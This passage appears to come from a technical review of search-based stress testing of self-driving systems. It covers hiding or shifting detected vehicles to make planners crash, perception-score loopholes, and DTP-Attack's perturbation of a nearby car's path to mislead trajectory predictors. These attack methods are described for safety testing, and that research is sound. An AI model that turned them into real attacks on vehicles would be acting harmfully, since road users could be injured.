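Take a scenario with 100 time steps, numbered 0 to 99, in which the ego vehicle shares the road with a van and two other cars. Suppose it hits the van only if the van is missing for all of steps 40 to 63. The first rollout uses perfect perception and the next three each hide one vehicle, which shows that only the van matters. Sadeghi and colleagues allow at most three bisection tries at each end, so the search continues like this:

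| Rollout | Van missing during steps | Collision? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50–99 | No | Must disappear earlier |
| 6 | 25–99 | Yes | Can disappear later |
| 7 | 37–99 | Yes | Start at 37 |
| 8 | 37–68 | Yes | Can reappear earlier |
| 9 | 37–52 | No | Must reappear later |
| 10 | 37–60 | No | End at 68 |

After ten rollouts, the search has found a 32-step interval, though 24 steps would have been enough. Finding both ends exactly would take about 13 bisection rollouts instead of six. Trying every possible interval for the van alone would take 5,050 rollouts.

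Bisection assumes that failure is monotone in the length of the interval: if hiding a vehicle for some period causes a crash, hiding it for longer does too. This is plausible when the ego vehicle is following another car, but less so at a junction. For example, the ego vehicle may be waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If that car is hidden throughout, the ego vehicle may turn at once and be gone before the car arrives. If the car is hidden only from two seconds before it reaches the junction, the ego vehicle may pull out directly in front of it. In that case, step 2 wrongly discards the car because hiding it throughout caused no collision.

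Even when the assumption holds, the search finds the failing interval that starts latest, and an earlier one might be shorter. The search uses a rollout to confirm each interval it returns, so if the assumption is wrong, it misses failures but reports no false ones.

Testing vehicles one at a time can also miss failures. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Check Your Blind Spots* that if two objects each justify hard braking, removing either one changes nothing, although removing both might. For example, a planner that stops for two cars standing side by side will still stop if one disappears, so the first phase would treat both as harmless.

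### Random changes to the hidden interval

The second phase brings the vehicle back for part of the interval, but in slightly the wrong place. In each round, the algorithm draws 100 random proposals. Each proposal picks a stretch of the hidden interval and restores the vehicle during it, displaced by up to 5 metres in a random direction and rotated by a random angle, typically around 6 degrees.

The algorithm first computes the perception score of all 100 proposals without running a simulation, using the positions from the previous rollout. It picks one at random from those that improve the score and runs a single rollout with it. If the ego vehicle still crashes, the algorithm keeps the change; otherwise, it goes back to the previous version.

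In the example, a proposal might restore detection of the van during steps 45 to 50, but place it 1.4 metres too far to the left. This reduces missed detections from 32 to 26. If the planner still hits the van, the search continues from this proposal.

Sadeghi and colleagues run 40 rounds, which score up to 4,000 proposals but need at most 40 rollouts. Replaying the starting interval takes one more and the first phase takes ten, so the whole search takes at most 51 rollouts. That is far fewer than label-only attacks on images need, because this search starts with a strong guess about what will go wrong and mostly has to adjust one vehicle over one stretch of time.

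The acceptance rule, but not the adaptive step sizes, comes from the Boundary Attack. A step can be 5 metres, which is more than the width of a lane.

### Two scores for perception quality

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) comes from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded driving with labelled objects. It combines mean average precision (mAP) with five kinds of error in the detected boxes:

$$\mathrm{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\mathrm{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1 - \min(1, E_k)\big)\Big]$$

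Average precision measures how many real objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are false, over a range of confidence thresholds. The five errors *E* are in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked. They are measured only for detections that software has matched to a real object. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, uses a nuScenes-style rule that matches a detection to an object if their centres are within 2 metres of each other.

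NDS penalizes errors rather lightly in this setting. The search leaves sizes and velocities correct, and Sadeghi and colleagues set the attribute error to zero, so three of the five error terms are always zero. After the first phase, the other two are also zero, because every vehicle that remains on the list is in exactly the right place. With all five at zero, the score is at least 0.5 however often a vehicle is missing. In the 100-step example, 268 of 300 detections remain. With no false detections, average precision is roughly the share found, so NDS is about 0.94 even though the van is missing for a third of the run.

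A gap like that matters much more to a planner than the same number of misses scattered over the run, since a tracker can fill in a missing frame. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore introduce a second score:

$$\text{NDS-t} = \frac{\mathrm{NDS} + (1 - \text{longest drop fraction})}{2}$$

The longest drop fraction is the largest share of any vehicle's track that is missing in one continuous gap. For the van it is 0.32, so NDS-t is (0.94 + 0.68)/2 = 0.81. Maximising NDS-t strongly favours breaking up the gap and replacing missing detections with misplaced ones.

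### Planners, tracker and traffic

Sadeghi and colleagues ran the search on two planners in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They tested the optimisation-based planner of Eiras and colleagues in three scenarios: overtaking a stationary vehicle while another approaches in the oncoming lane, turning left at a T-junction across oncoming traffic, and turning right at a T-junction. They tested a planner based on the IDM in two: following a car at constant speed, and following a car that overtakes a stationary vehicle. They did not test both planners in any one scenario, so the results cannot show whether errors that make one fail would also make the other fail.

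The corrupted list passes through a tracker before it reaches the planner. The tracker is based on a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time, and assumes that each vehicle keeps its velocity. It assigns a new detection to an existing track if the two are within 2 metres. It drops a vehicle from its output only after a full second without a detection, so a single missed frame should have almost no effect on the planner.

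The other cars replay the paths they took in the rollout with perfect perception, so an oncoming car never brakes for an ego vehicle that pulls out in front of it, although a human driver would usually try to.

### What the search found

The search produced a crash in all five scenarios. The table shows the results when the metric was NDS.

| Scenario | Planner | Missed / correct after hiding | NDS | Missed / correct after random changes | NDS |
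|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | IDM | 172 / 293 | 0.79 | 148 / 327 | 0.81 |
| Following an overtaking car | IDM | 69 / 613 | 0.94 | 67 / 615 | 0.94 |
| Overtaking | Optimisation-based | 63 / 278 | 0.89 | 22 / 706 | 0.96 |
| Right turn | Optimisation-based | 70 / 747 | 0.95 | 27 / 600 | 0.97 |
| Left turn | Optimisation-based | 48 / 330 | 0.93 | 1 / 389 | 0.98 |

The left turn is the most striking case, with one missed detection and 389 correct ones, where "correct" means only that the vehicle was on the list. The single missed frame does not explain the crash, because the tracker would have filled it in. The search began with 48 misses and ended with one, so it had restored about 47 detections in slightly wrong positions. The mean position error over all 389 detections was 0.06 metres, or about 23 metres in total. If all of that error fell on the restored detections, each was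 off by about half a metre.

Sadeghi and colleagues saw the same thing in the sample frames. The errors cluster when the ego vehicle is close to the car it will hit, and some shift a little further each time, gradually pulling the tracker away from the car's true position. Other vehicles generally have no perception errors, which is unsurprising because the method's first phase hides one vehicle at a time.

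In lane following, by contrast, the car ahead was still missing in 148 of 475 detections (31%) after the random changes. A detector that misses the car in front that often is obviously faulty, so this example shows more about how lenient NDS is than about the planner. The IDM brakes as hard as it needs to once the car reappears, so the car probably has to stay undetected until it is too late to stop. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that failures may also be harder to find because the task is simple. In the other IDM scenario, the random phase removed only two misses and left the score unchanged.

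Maximising NDS-t left fewer misses in most scenarios: 63 in lane following, 35 behind the overtaking car, 2 in the overtake, 6 in the right turn and 1 in the left turn. The position errors were usually larger, reaching a mean of 0.55 metres in lane following. Some of the miss percentages in the study's text look ten times too small. For example, it gives 0.074% for the right turn, but 6 misses out of 813 detections is 0.74%.

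Some of the other numbers are also hard to interpret. The overtaking scenario has 341 detections after the first phase and 728 after the second, presumably because the later rollout lasted longer before the crash. With the same number of misses, a longer run gets a higher score even if detection is no better in the dangerous part. Some NDS-t values also don't match the printed definition. In lane following, the first phase hides one car for one continuous interval, so with 172 misses out of 465 detections, the longest drop fraction should be at least 0.37 and NDS-t at most 0.71, but the study's table gives 0.85. Sadeghi and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the NDS results are safer to rely on.

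They compare the scores with those of BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar, on real nuScenes recordings. Most of the attacks score above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's results, and most of those that maximise NDS-t beat every score in the nuScenes validation set, so neither score would reveal a problem. The high scores don't show that the errors resemble the output of an unusually good detector, because a real detector makes small mistakes about almost every car in a busy street. The simulated scenes contain few cars, and perception is perfect except for one vehicle during one part of the run.

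### What 100 safe samples prove

To make the test fair, Sadeghi and colleagues first made their system robust to ordinary errors. They used a perception error model, a probability distribution over a detector's outputs given the true scene. With this model, a tester can imitate a detector in simulation without rendering camera or lidar data.

Their model is a small neural network trained on BEVFusion's output. For each vehicle, it takes the position, size, heading, class and the share of the vehicle hidden behind others. It returns the probability that the detector finds the vehicle and, if it does, a Student's t-distribution for the position error, which makes large errors more likely than a normal distribution would.

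They then adjusted the system's settings until 100 random error sequences from the model caused no collision in any scenario. This test can miss failure rates of a few percent. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in 100 independent samples is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 4.8% for *p* = 3%. Passing therefore rules out failure rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but a system that crashes on average once in 40 runs would still pass about 8% of the time. The 3% limit also assumes that the samples were drawn after the settings were fixed. Trying several settings and keeping the one with no collisions partly selects for luck.

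Such failures can be so rare that a small test will probably miss them. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) added random sensor noise to an IDM car at an intersection and ran simulations for three weeks. When the other car came from the north, 1,892 of 2.5 million runs ended in a collision. When it came from the south, it took 707 million runs to collect 1,028 collisions. A test of 100 runs would have found no collisions 93% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second. The lack of crashes in the tuning test is therefore consistent with the crashes that the search found later.

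The error model itself may also make some failures look rarer than they are. It treats misses in successive frames as independent, so if each miss has a 10% chance, 48 in a row have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁸. But a real detector can miss a car for 48 frames for a single reason, such as an unusual paint pattern. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reviews error models that learn such persistence from production data, including hidden Markov models and recurrent generative networks. A hundred samples from one of these models would have been a harder test.

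### Likely errors and probable failures

Sadeghi and colleagues also judged how plausible the attacks were by using the error model to compute the log-likelihood of each error sequence. The attacks ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles of real BEVFusion output. The random phase lowered the likelihood as the errors became more specific. When they made likelihood the target of the search, the attacks reached the 99th percentile in every scenario except the right turn. In the most likely attack they found for the left turn, the car goes undetected 47 times, and its reported position is almost exact whenever it is detected.

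These rankings don't establish that the failures are likely, because a likelihood for a continuous quantity is a density, and the point with the highest density can be one that nobody ever observes. Suppose a detector's position errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in each of two directions. The log density is highest at zero error, where it is 0.57. Its average over real errors is 1 lower, at −0.43. Across sequences of 300 independent detections, that average has a standard deviation of only about 0.06. A sequence of 300 perfect positions, which a real detector would never produce, would therefore score about 17 standard deviations above a typical real one.

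Most detections in the attacks are perfect, so a high ranking is expected and is not very informative. The printed log-likelihoods lie between −1.25 and 2.73, which suggests that they are averages per detection, and averaging may hide the rare errors. Under the assumption above, 48 misses with a 10% chance each would lower the average over 378 detections by only about 0.3, although the chance of all 48 happening together is tiny.

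The quantity that matters for safety is the total probability of all the error sequences that cause a failure:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \int_{F} p(\mathbf{e})\,d\mathbf{e}$$

Here **e** is a complete sequence of errors, *p* is its density under the error model, and *F* is the set of sequences that make the planner fail. A high density at one point of *F* adds almost nothing to the integral if the surrounding region is tiny. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody can compute the region or the integral in practice.

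### Isolated failures

Sadeghi and colleagues did, however, examine the inputs around each attack by randomly switching detections on or off and adding random position errors. A single number set both the probability of a switch and the standard deviation of the position errors. For each value, they averaged the results of ten random perturbations over all scenarios. As the perturbations got stronger, the share of rollouts that still crashed fell quickly, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. They conclude that the failures are relatively isolated and surrounded by harmless inputs of similar quality.

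This is good evidence that a given attack would rarely happen by chance, but weaker evidence about the total risk, because there may be a great many isolated failures. The perturbation is also a poor test of some attacks. If each detection has a 1% chance of being switched, there is only a 23% chance that all 148 misses in the lane-following attack remain. A single restored detection can put the car back on the tracker's list for a full second, which may be enough for the planner to brake. A detector that loses a car for a persistent reason would not start detecting it again at random. A fairer test would shift the start and end of the whole run of misses, or change the position error of several frames together.

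### Search without a probability

In reply to doubts about realism, Sadeghi and colleagues argue that finding failures and estimating their probability are separate tasks. Estimating a failure rate by random sampling also depends on an error model, and if the model is wrong, so is the estimate. A direct search for failures depends less on the model and can find a dangerous error that the model wrongly treats as almost impossible. If the perception in an attack looks obviously terrible to an engineer but NDS is 0.95, the attack has exposed a fault in NDS.

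This is a reasonable defence of the method as a debugging tool. An engineer can replay a crash, see that a slowly drifting position misled the tracker, and fix the tracker without knowing how often such a crash would happen. But if she has 50 such crashes and limited time, she has to decide which to work on first, and neither NDS nor the likelihood of a single sequence gives her a sensible order. The argument also does not support claims about how safe the system is. Sadeghi and colleagues make no such claims, and say they cannot establish whether the total probability exceeds a safety threshold.

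### Later tests of the same idea

Nobody appears to have repeated the two-phase search on a planner from 2025 or 2026. The study by Sadeghi and colleagues is a November 2023 preprint with no later version or listed venue. Several newer studies test parts of its argument with other methods.

*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) is the closest work in aim. It criticises the earlier study for using simple synthetic scenes and an error model that treats each vehicle separately. Such a model cannot produce two detections of the same car, or give a whole row of parked cars the same wrong heading. *EMPERROR*'s own error model uses the entire scene, including the map, and can add false detections. On most measures, it reproduced the errors of three modern camera-based detectors more accurately than the simpler models tested.

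Hanselmann and colleagues then searched the model for errors that would make a learned planner's path collide with another road user in real nuScenes scenes. To keep the errors plausible, they limited how far the search could move from the model's average prediction. With the loosest limit and errors modelled on the detector BEVFormer, the collision rate rose from 3.36% to 6.20% of scenes. For another detector, they checked that the errors in successful attacks were no larger overall than its real ones. These results support the main claim of Sadeghi and colleagues, since ordinary-looking errors caused collisions on more realistic data. However, about 94% of scenes had no collision even under attack, which suggests that such failures are much less common than a success in five out of five scenarios would imply. The two results are hard to compare directly because Hanselmann and colleagues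 used gradients and an open-loop test, in which the planner produced a three-second path once and could not correct it.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks as a black box by adding noise to the perceived position of a vehicle cutting in ahead. In 2,000 rollouts with random noise, the truck never crashed, which puts the failure rate below about 0.15% at 95% confidence. After 1,000 training rollouts, a search guided by the closest distance between the vehicles found nine collisions in 300 rollouts. They estimate that the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the collisions and that the other five were planner failures.

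Warner and colleagues address the untrustworthy error model by treating the noise distribution as a specification of the worst perception the system should ever have, rather than as an imitation of a detector. The noise has a standard deviation along the road of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres away. They argue that a sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe as the simulations suggest. That seems right for the size of the errors but not for their timing. A steady error of 2 metres in one direction can be more dangerous than random errors of the same size, because a tracker averages the random ones out.

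They also report that the noise leading to the collisions in this search was about as likely as ordinary random noise. The comparison is rough because they add up log-probabilities over the whole run when there is no collision, but only up to the impact when there is one. The log-probabilities are negative, so a run cut short by a collision can look more likely even if its noise was less likely at each step.

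Missed vehicles may explain only a small part of the crashes of end-to-end planners. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined collisions of two such planners in scenarios with a threatening vehicle. The system had detected that vehicle in 95.9% of the collision episodes for DiffusionDrive and 95.8% for SparseDrive. The paper concludes that planning is the bottleneck, but it counted a vehicle as detected if the system found it in at least half of the relevant frames. The vehicle in the left-turn attack, with one miss in 390 detections and a drifting position, would easily count as detected. The result therefore shows that crashes rarely happen because the system misses the vehicle completely, but not how many involve short gaps in detection or wrong positions.

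*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Ho, 2026) gives stronger evidence that better perception scores do not always mean better driving. Pham Cong and Ho ran the same detector at low and high resolution and fed both outputs to several driving systems, including the IDM and PDM-Closed. When the higher resolution changed the quality of a decision, it made the decision worse in 34% to 62% of cases, depending on the test. In one frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but placed it in the car's path when it was to the side, so the controller braked hard for no reason. These were real detections with no adversary involved. Each test covered a single decision, so the results do not show how often a worse decision would have ended in a crash.

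Pham Cong and colleagues turn the hiding test around. They insert a hypothetical object at many positions around the car and record where it would change the planner's action. For a planner π, a scene *S* and an object *o* in state *x*, the sensitive states are

$$Z(S) = \{x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \neq \pi(S)\}$$

When perception misses a single vehicle, the car's action can change only if that vehicle is in this set. The test needs only the planner's outputs, so it also works on a black-box planner. Using it to choose which parts of the camera image to examine more closely reproduced the action chosen with full high-resolution perception in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames on three datasets, with about a quarter of the pixels. A tester could use the same method to choose which vehicles to hide and when, including a car that step 2 of the older search would discard because hiding it for the whole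 run was safe.

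## Boundary search over the movements of a nearby vehicle

A searcher can also mislead a planner without corrupting its perception, by changing how a nearby car moves. In a modular system, the predictor forecasts each car's path from its last few seconds of movement. If a car in the next lane drifts slightly towards the ego vehicle, the predictor may forecast a lane change, and the planner may brake for one that never happens. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) searches for such movements with a version of the Boundary Attack. Most earlier attacks on predictors had more access to the model, and Yan and Yin noted in 2025 that much of this research still assumed full knowledge of it.

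### How a small movement bends a forecast

Suppose a car is driving straight in the lane to the right of the ego vehicle. A simple predictor receives the car's position every half second and extrapolates its movement from the last two positions. If the last position is shifted 0.45 metres to the left, the predictor calculates a leftward speed of 0.9 metres per second and predicts that the car will be 3.15 metres left of its true path after three seconds. Lanes are about 3.7 metres wide, so this would put the car mostly in the ego vehicle's lane.

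Real predictors are neural networks that can use more of the car's history, and some also use a map. But *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2022) found that one of the three predictors it tested relied mainly on the car's last two positions.

It is debatable whether such a forecast is a mistake. A car moving sideways at 0.9 metres per second crosses a lane in about four seconds, so a human driver might also expect a lane change. The forecast counts as wrong only because the car then goes straight. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) warn that a large change to a car's past path may change what that path means. If it does, a different forecast does not reveal a weakness in the predictor.

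### DTP-Attack step by step

The search needs a yes-or-no test, but a predictor returns positions. Li and colleagues therefore measure how far the forecast deviates in a chosen direction and compare the average with a threshold θ:

$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(p_i - s_i)\cdot g_i, \qquad \text{yes if } d > \theta$$

Here *p* is the forecast position at each of *L* future steps, *s* is the car's true position, and *g* is a unit vector pointing left, right, forwards or backwards. The threshold is 2 metres for left and right and 3 metres for forwards and backwards. For the simple predictor above, with six future steps, the test gives:

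| Leftward shift of last position | Forecast deviation at each step (m) | Average (m) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m | 0.90, 1.35, 1.80, 2.25, 2.70, 3.15 | 2.03 | Yes |
| 0.44 m | 0.88, 1.32, 1.76, 2.20, 2.64, 3.08 | 1.98 | No |

A second version of the test ignores direction. It checks whether the average displacement error (the mean distance between forecast and true positions) exceeds a threshold. The test can instead use the error at the final step.

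The search treats all of the car's past positions together as a single point and moves that point:

1. Draw random paths near the original until one gives a yes.
2. Move this starting path towards the original, which brings it close to the boundary.
3. Take a random sideways step, at right angles to the line between the current path and the original. If the answer is no, shorten the step by 5% and draw again.
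4. Take a forward step of length 0.1 towards the original. If the answer is no, shorten it by 10% and try again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the forward step is shorter than 10⁻⁶, the distance to the original has almost stopped changing, or the search has run for 1,000 rounds.

This algorithm's sideways and forward steps are essentially the same as those of the Boundary Attack, though Li and colleagues call the algorithm novel and do not cite that attack. Their search adjusts only 8 or 12 numbers, because a path in their experiments has four or six past positions, whereas an ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers. Each query is one call to the predictor, which takes much less computation than a rollout. In their tests, most of the improvement came within 300 queries.

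### Results on two predictors

Li and colleagues attacked two predictors, Trajectron++ and Grip++, on nuScenes and on Apolloscape, another dataset of recorded urban driving. They randomly selected 100 scenarios from each dataset. On nuScenes, they also tested a version of Trajectron++ that takes a map as input. An attack on the apparent manoeuvre counted as successful if it passed the threshold test and the altered path also satisfied a model of what a real vehicle can do.

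| Predictor | Dataset | Success at shifting the manoeuvre | Average displacement error, before → after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip++ | nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 → 8.27 m | 1.9× |
| Grip++ | Apolloscape | 76% | 1.66 → 4.68 m | 2.8× |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 → 8.15 m | 2.1× |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 80% | 1.00 → 4.23 m | 4.2× |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 41% | 1.99 → 4.05 m | 2.0× |

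The map roughly halved the success rate. Zhang and colleagues had already found that adding a map to Trajectron++ reduced its error by 31% under attack and by 22% on ordinary paths. They suggest that a predictor with a map relies less on the car's past positions, which are the input an attacker can change.

The increases in displacement error are less informative than they seem, because the search looks for the smallest change to the path that still pushes the error past a threshold. The thresholds were 7.5 metres on nuScenes and 3.5 metres on Apolloscape, and in four of the five settings the error under attack was slightly above them. A higher threshold would have produced a larger proportional increase but required a larger change to the path. In the fifth setting, which used the map, the average error was 4.05 metres, well below the threshold. Either the search usually failed there or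 Li and colleagues used a lower threshold that they do not report.

The size of the changes is also uncertain. The abstract gives success rates of 41% to 81% "with perturbations below 0.45 m", but the published sizes, from 0.12 to 0.45, are for the attacks on displacement error. These sizes are labelled as mean squared errors but given in metres. If they are squared distances, the typical change was between 0.35 and 0.67 metres.

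Li and colleagues argue that the search needs no physical limits, because a path that stays close to a real one will be drivable. Their results only partly support this. The average deviation was just above the threshold in every setting, including the one where 41% of attacks succeeded. Unless those averages exclude failed attacks, many of those attacks must have passed the threshold test with a path that no real car could follow.

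Positions half a second apart can also make an impossible movement look possible. In the example above, the sideways speed appears to rise from 0 to 0.9 m/s in half a second, an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². But a car that went straight until the second-last position would need about 3.6 m/s² to move 0.45 metres sideways in that half second. Cao and colleagues therefore reconstruct a dense path between the recorded positions before checking whether a car could drive it.

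### How much the searcher must know

Li and colleagues say that their method suits real attackers because it uses only binary decisions. But computing those decisions requires the complete forecast and the nearby car's true future path. An attacker who drives that car can plan its path, but the forecast stays inside the ego vehicle's computer. Only a tester, or an attacker with a copy of the predictor, has both.

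Anyone who can check whether *d* exceeds 2 metres also knows *d*, so using only the yes-or-no result is a choice of method, as it was for Sadeghi and colleagues. Li and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that score-based attacks get stuck against rigid physical limits. But a score-based search could also minimise the distance to the original path, so their argument is against the rigid limits rather than the use of a score.

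Score-based methods can target a particular manoeuvre, contrary to the paper's claim. Zhang and colleagues introduced essentially the same directional measure in 2022 and used it as a score, both with and without gradients.

### Comparison with particle-swarm search

For their gradient-free method, Zhang and colleagues use particle-swarm optimisation. It keeps ten candidate changes to the path, called particles, and scores each by the forecast deviation it causes. In each round, it moves every particle towards both that particle's best change so far and the group's best. With 100 rounds, this takes about 1,000 forecasts. No position may move by more than 1 metre, and the search scales back any change that breaks its limits on speed or acceleration.

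On Apolloscape, particle swarm search did about as well as an attack with gradients. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small search space of only a few two-dimensional positions under tight limits. Particle swarm is therefore a strong baseline for DTP-Attack. Li and colleagues report that DTP-Attack beat both particle swarm and a simple black-box attack designed for images.

The comparison favours DTP-Attack, though. Li and colleagues ran it first and used its results to limit how far the rival methods could change a path. This keeps the changes similar in size, but DTP-Attack looks for the smallest change that passes the threshold, so the limit left its rivals little room to search. A particle swarm, by contrast, searches for the largest deviation within a fixed limit. A fairer test would set the limit independently, or let each method find the smallest change it needs. Li and colleagues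 also cite the narrow spread of their results as evidence of control, but a search that settles at a threshold will produce similar deviations by design.

The query budget is unclear too. Li and colleagues say that every method had 1,000 queries per scenario, yet the case they illustrate uses 2,007. There, the difference from the original path fell from 9.48 to 1.20 within 24 queries and reached 0.29 only at the end. The algorithm's limit of 1,000 probably applies to rounds, each of which needs at least two queries. If the main results came from full runs, DTP-Attack had about twice the query budget of the other methods. The extra queries may not have mattered much, since most runs levelled off early.

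Realistic limits on the car's movement can matter more than the search method. Zhang and colleagues took their limits from the statistics of each dataset. According to Cao and colleagues, nuScenes contains recorded accelerations above 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. When Cao and colleagues reran the 2022 attack, 9% to 14% of its paths broke a realistic limit on how sharply a car can turn. With corrected limits, the attack raised the displacement error of AgentFormer, another predictor, only from 1.83 to 1.88 metres. Cao and colleagues' own gradient-based attack raised it to 3.39 metres within the same kind of limits.

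### From a wrong forecast to a driving failure

Li and colleagues never run a planner, so their claim that a false left-turn forecast "would trigger collision avoidance responses including emergency braking" is an untested prediction. Their test uses a single forecast, whereas a planner receives many during a manoeuvre and can correct its plan.

A wrong forecast may also be harmless. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, placed pieces of cardboard around a parked car to disturb the lidar of a test vehicle driving past. With random placement, the predictor forecast that the parked car would move, but away from the test vehicle's path. They then searched for positions that made the forecast cross the planned path, and the test vehicle braked suddenly. The same positions did not work when the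 test vehicle approached at a higher speed.

*Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, Han and colleagues, CVPR 2025) made this kind of attack last longer. The method uses gradients to find the errors in the parked car's apparent position that would bring its forecast path closest to the ego vehicle's plan over five successive frames. It then uses a particle swarm to search for places to put three small objects so that the lidar system makes those errors. Across 50 nuScenes scenes, the attack moved the ego vehicle's planned path by 2.39 metres on average, compared with 1.19 metres for the method of Lou and colleagues. The "collision rate" rose from 42% to 64%. The parked car never moves, so these collisions are presumably overlaps between its forecast path and the ego vehicle's planned path, not crashes.

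A forecast error too small to meet DTP-Attack's threshold can still cause hard braking. In one case from the 2022 study, Zhang and colleagues changed a car's path by at most half a metre over three seconds, which raised the average sideways deviation of its forecasts from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, still below the threshold. Under the planning logic of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the ego vehicle would have braked at 12 m/s², beyond the software's limit for normal driving. The team also reproduced a false lane change on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator, where it made the car brake.

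Cao and colleagues tested the effect on planners more systematically, using gradients to choose the nearby car's path and replaying the recorded paths of other road users. They ran a rule-based planner and one based on model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short plan. When the ego vehicle followed one six-second plan without revising it, the rule-based planner had collisions in 26 of 150 cases and the predictive planner in 10. Replanning every half second reduced these numbers to 12 and 7, even though the attack now targeted six successive forecasts. The predictive planner also left the road in 43 cases without replanning and 23 with it. So forecast errors can cause driving failures, but replanning prevents many of them. The comparison does not include failure counts without an attack, so some of these failures may have had other causes.

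Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) report the most complete recent test in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*. They study vehicles that share sensor data, where a malicious participant can make a nearby car appear up to half a metre from its true position. Repeating such shifts over three frames produced about 1.4 metres of tracking error, which the predictor typically amplified to 3–5 metres.

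Larger forecast errors did not reliably mean more danger. On simulated data, attacks using the gradients of the ego vehicle's predictor, GRIP++, raised the average displacement error above 9 metres, and the forecast car came within 3 metres of the ego vehicle in 25% to 46% of cases. When the ego vehicle used Trajectron++ instead, the average error was about 5 metres, but the car came that close in 38% to 50% of cases. The median errors for the two predictors were much closer together, so a few huge but harmless errors may have inflated the GRIP++ average.

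Zhang, Zhang and Mao then ran the attack in CARLA with the full chain of perception, tracking, prediction and adaptive cruise control. When the attack made a car in the next lane appear to move into the ego vehicle's lane, it caused false braking in 9 of 12 runs, with an average drop in speed of 11.7 km/h. When it made a stopped car that partly blocked the lane appear to be outside the lane, it delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst of these, the ego vehicle was 0.1 seconds from impact and could no longer stop safely. A cruise controller cannot steer around an obstacle, so a planner that can might do better in the second test. False braking on an empty road is not a collision, and whether it counts as a failure depends on the driving rule.

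These results make it plausible that some of DTP-Attack's paths would cause failures, but they don't show how many would. A tester could find out by replacing the threshold on the forecast with a driving rule. Each query would then require a rollout, as in AdvSim, an earlier method that searches over nearby cars' paths with the whole driving system running.

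## Searching with a graded measure of danger

When each rollout returns a number instead of a pass or fail, a search can make progress before it finds any failure. It therefore does not need to start from a successful attack, unlike the searches of Sadeghi and colleagues and of Li and colleagues.

### Three safe rollouts

Suppose a car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle, and a tester varies the gap it leaves. The driving rule is the same as in the van example, measured as the closest distance minus half a metre. The figures are invented.

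| Gap at cut-in | Closest distance | *r* | Answer with decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 4 m | 3.5 | Pass |
| 12 m | 2 m | 1.5 | Pass |
| 10 m | 0.5 m | 0 | Pass |

The pass/fail decisions are identical for all three rollouts, so they give the tester no reason to prefer a smaller gap to a larger one. The scores show that the tester should try a smaller gap. Between the last two rollouts, *r* fell by 0.75 for each metre taken off the gap, so a cut-in at slightly under 10 metres should cause a failure. The tester still has to run it, because the planner might brake harder when the gap is smaller.

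Software testers distinguish a fitness function, which gives each test a number, from an oracle, which decides whether the test failed. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) illustrates the distinction with an example in which the fitness is the car's greatest distance from the centre line, and the oracle reports a failure when that distance exceeds a threshold. The two can also measure different things, in which case a search may keep improving its score without getting closer to a failure.

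Scores also help only where they vary. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), a study of software unrelated to driving, found that guided search beat random search on most of the systems tested while sending fewer requests. But most of the fitness landscape was flat, meaning that similar tests got the same score, and scores varied less where random search did better.

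Besides distance, another common measure of danger is time to collision. *AgentDrive* (2026) computes it by dividing the gap to the vehicle ahead by the speed at which the gap closes, and classes less than 1 second as a near miss and less than 0.5 seconds as unsafe. For the van 20 metres ahead, with the ego vehicle 3 m/s faster, the time to collision is 6.7 seconds. If the ego vehicle followed half a metre behind the van and matched its speed, there would be no finite time to collision, although by distance this is almost a crash. The choice of measure therefore determines which safe rollouts the search tries to make worse.

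### One AdvSim query

Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, used score-based search on complete lidar-based driving systems. They start from a recorded scene and change the path of one nearby vehicle, usually the closest. Each query has four steps:

1. Choose new controls for the vehicle and compute its path.
2. Alter the recorded lidar data to match the new path.
3. Run the whole driving system on the altered data and collect its plan.
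4. Score the plan, and use all the scores so far to choose the next controls.

The path comes from a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as a front and a rear wheel joined by a rod. With position (*x*, *y*), heading θ, speed *v*, path curvature κ and acceleration *a*, its equations are

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \quad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \quad \dot\theta = v\kappa, \quad \dot v = a$$

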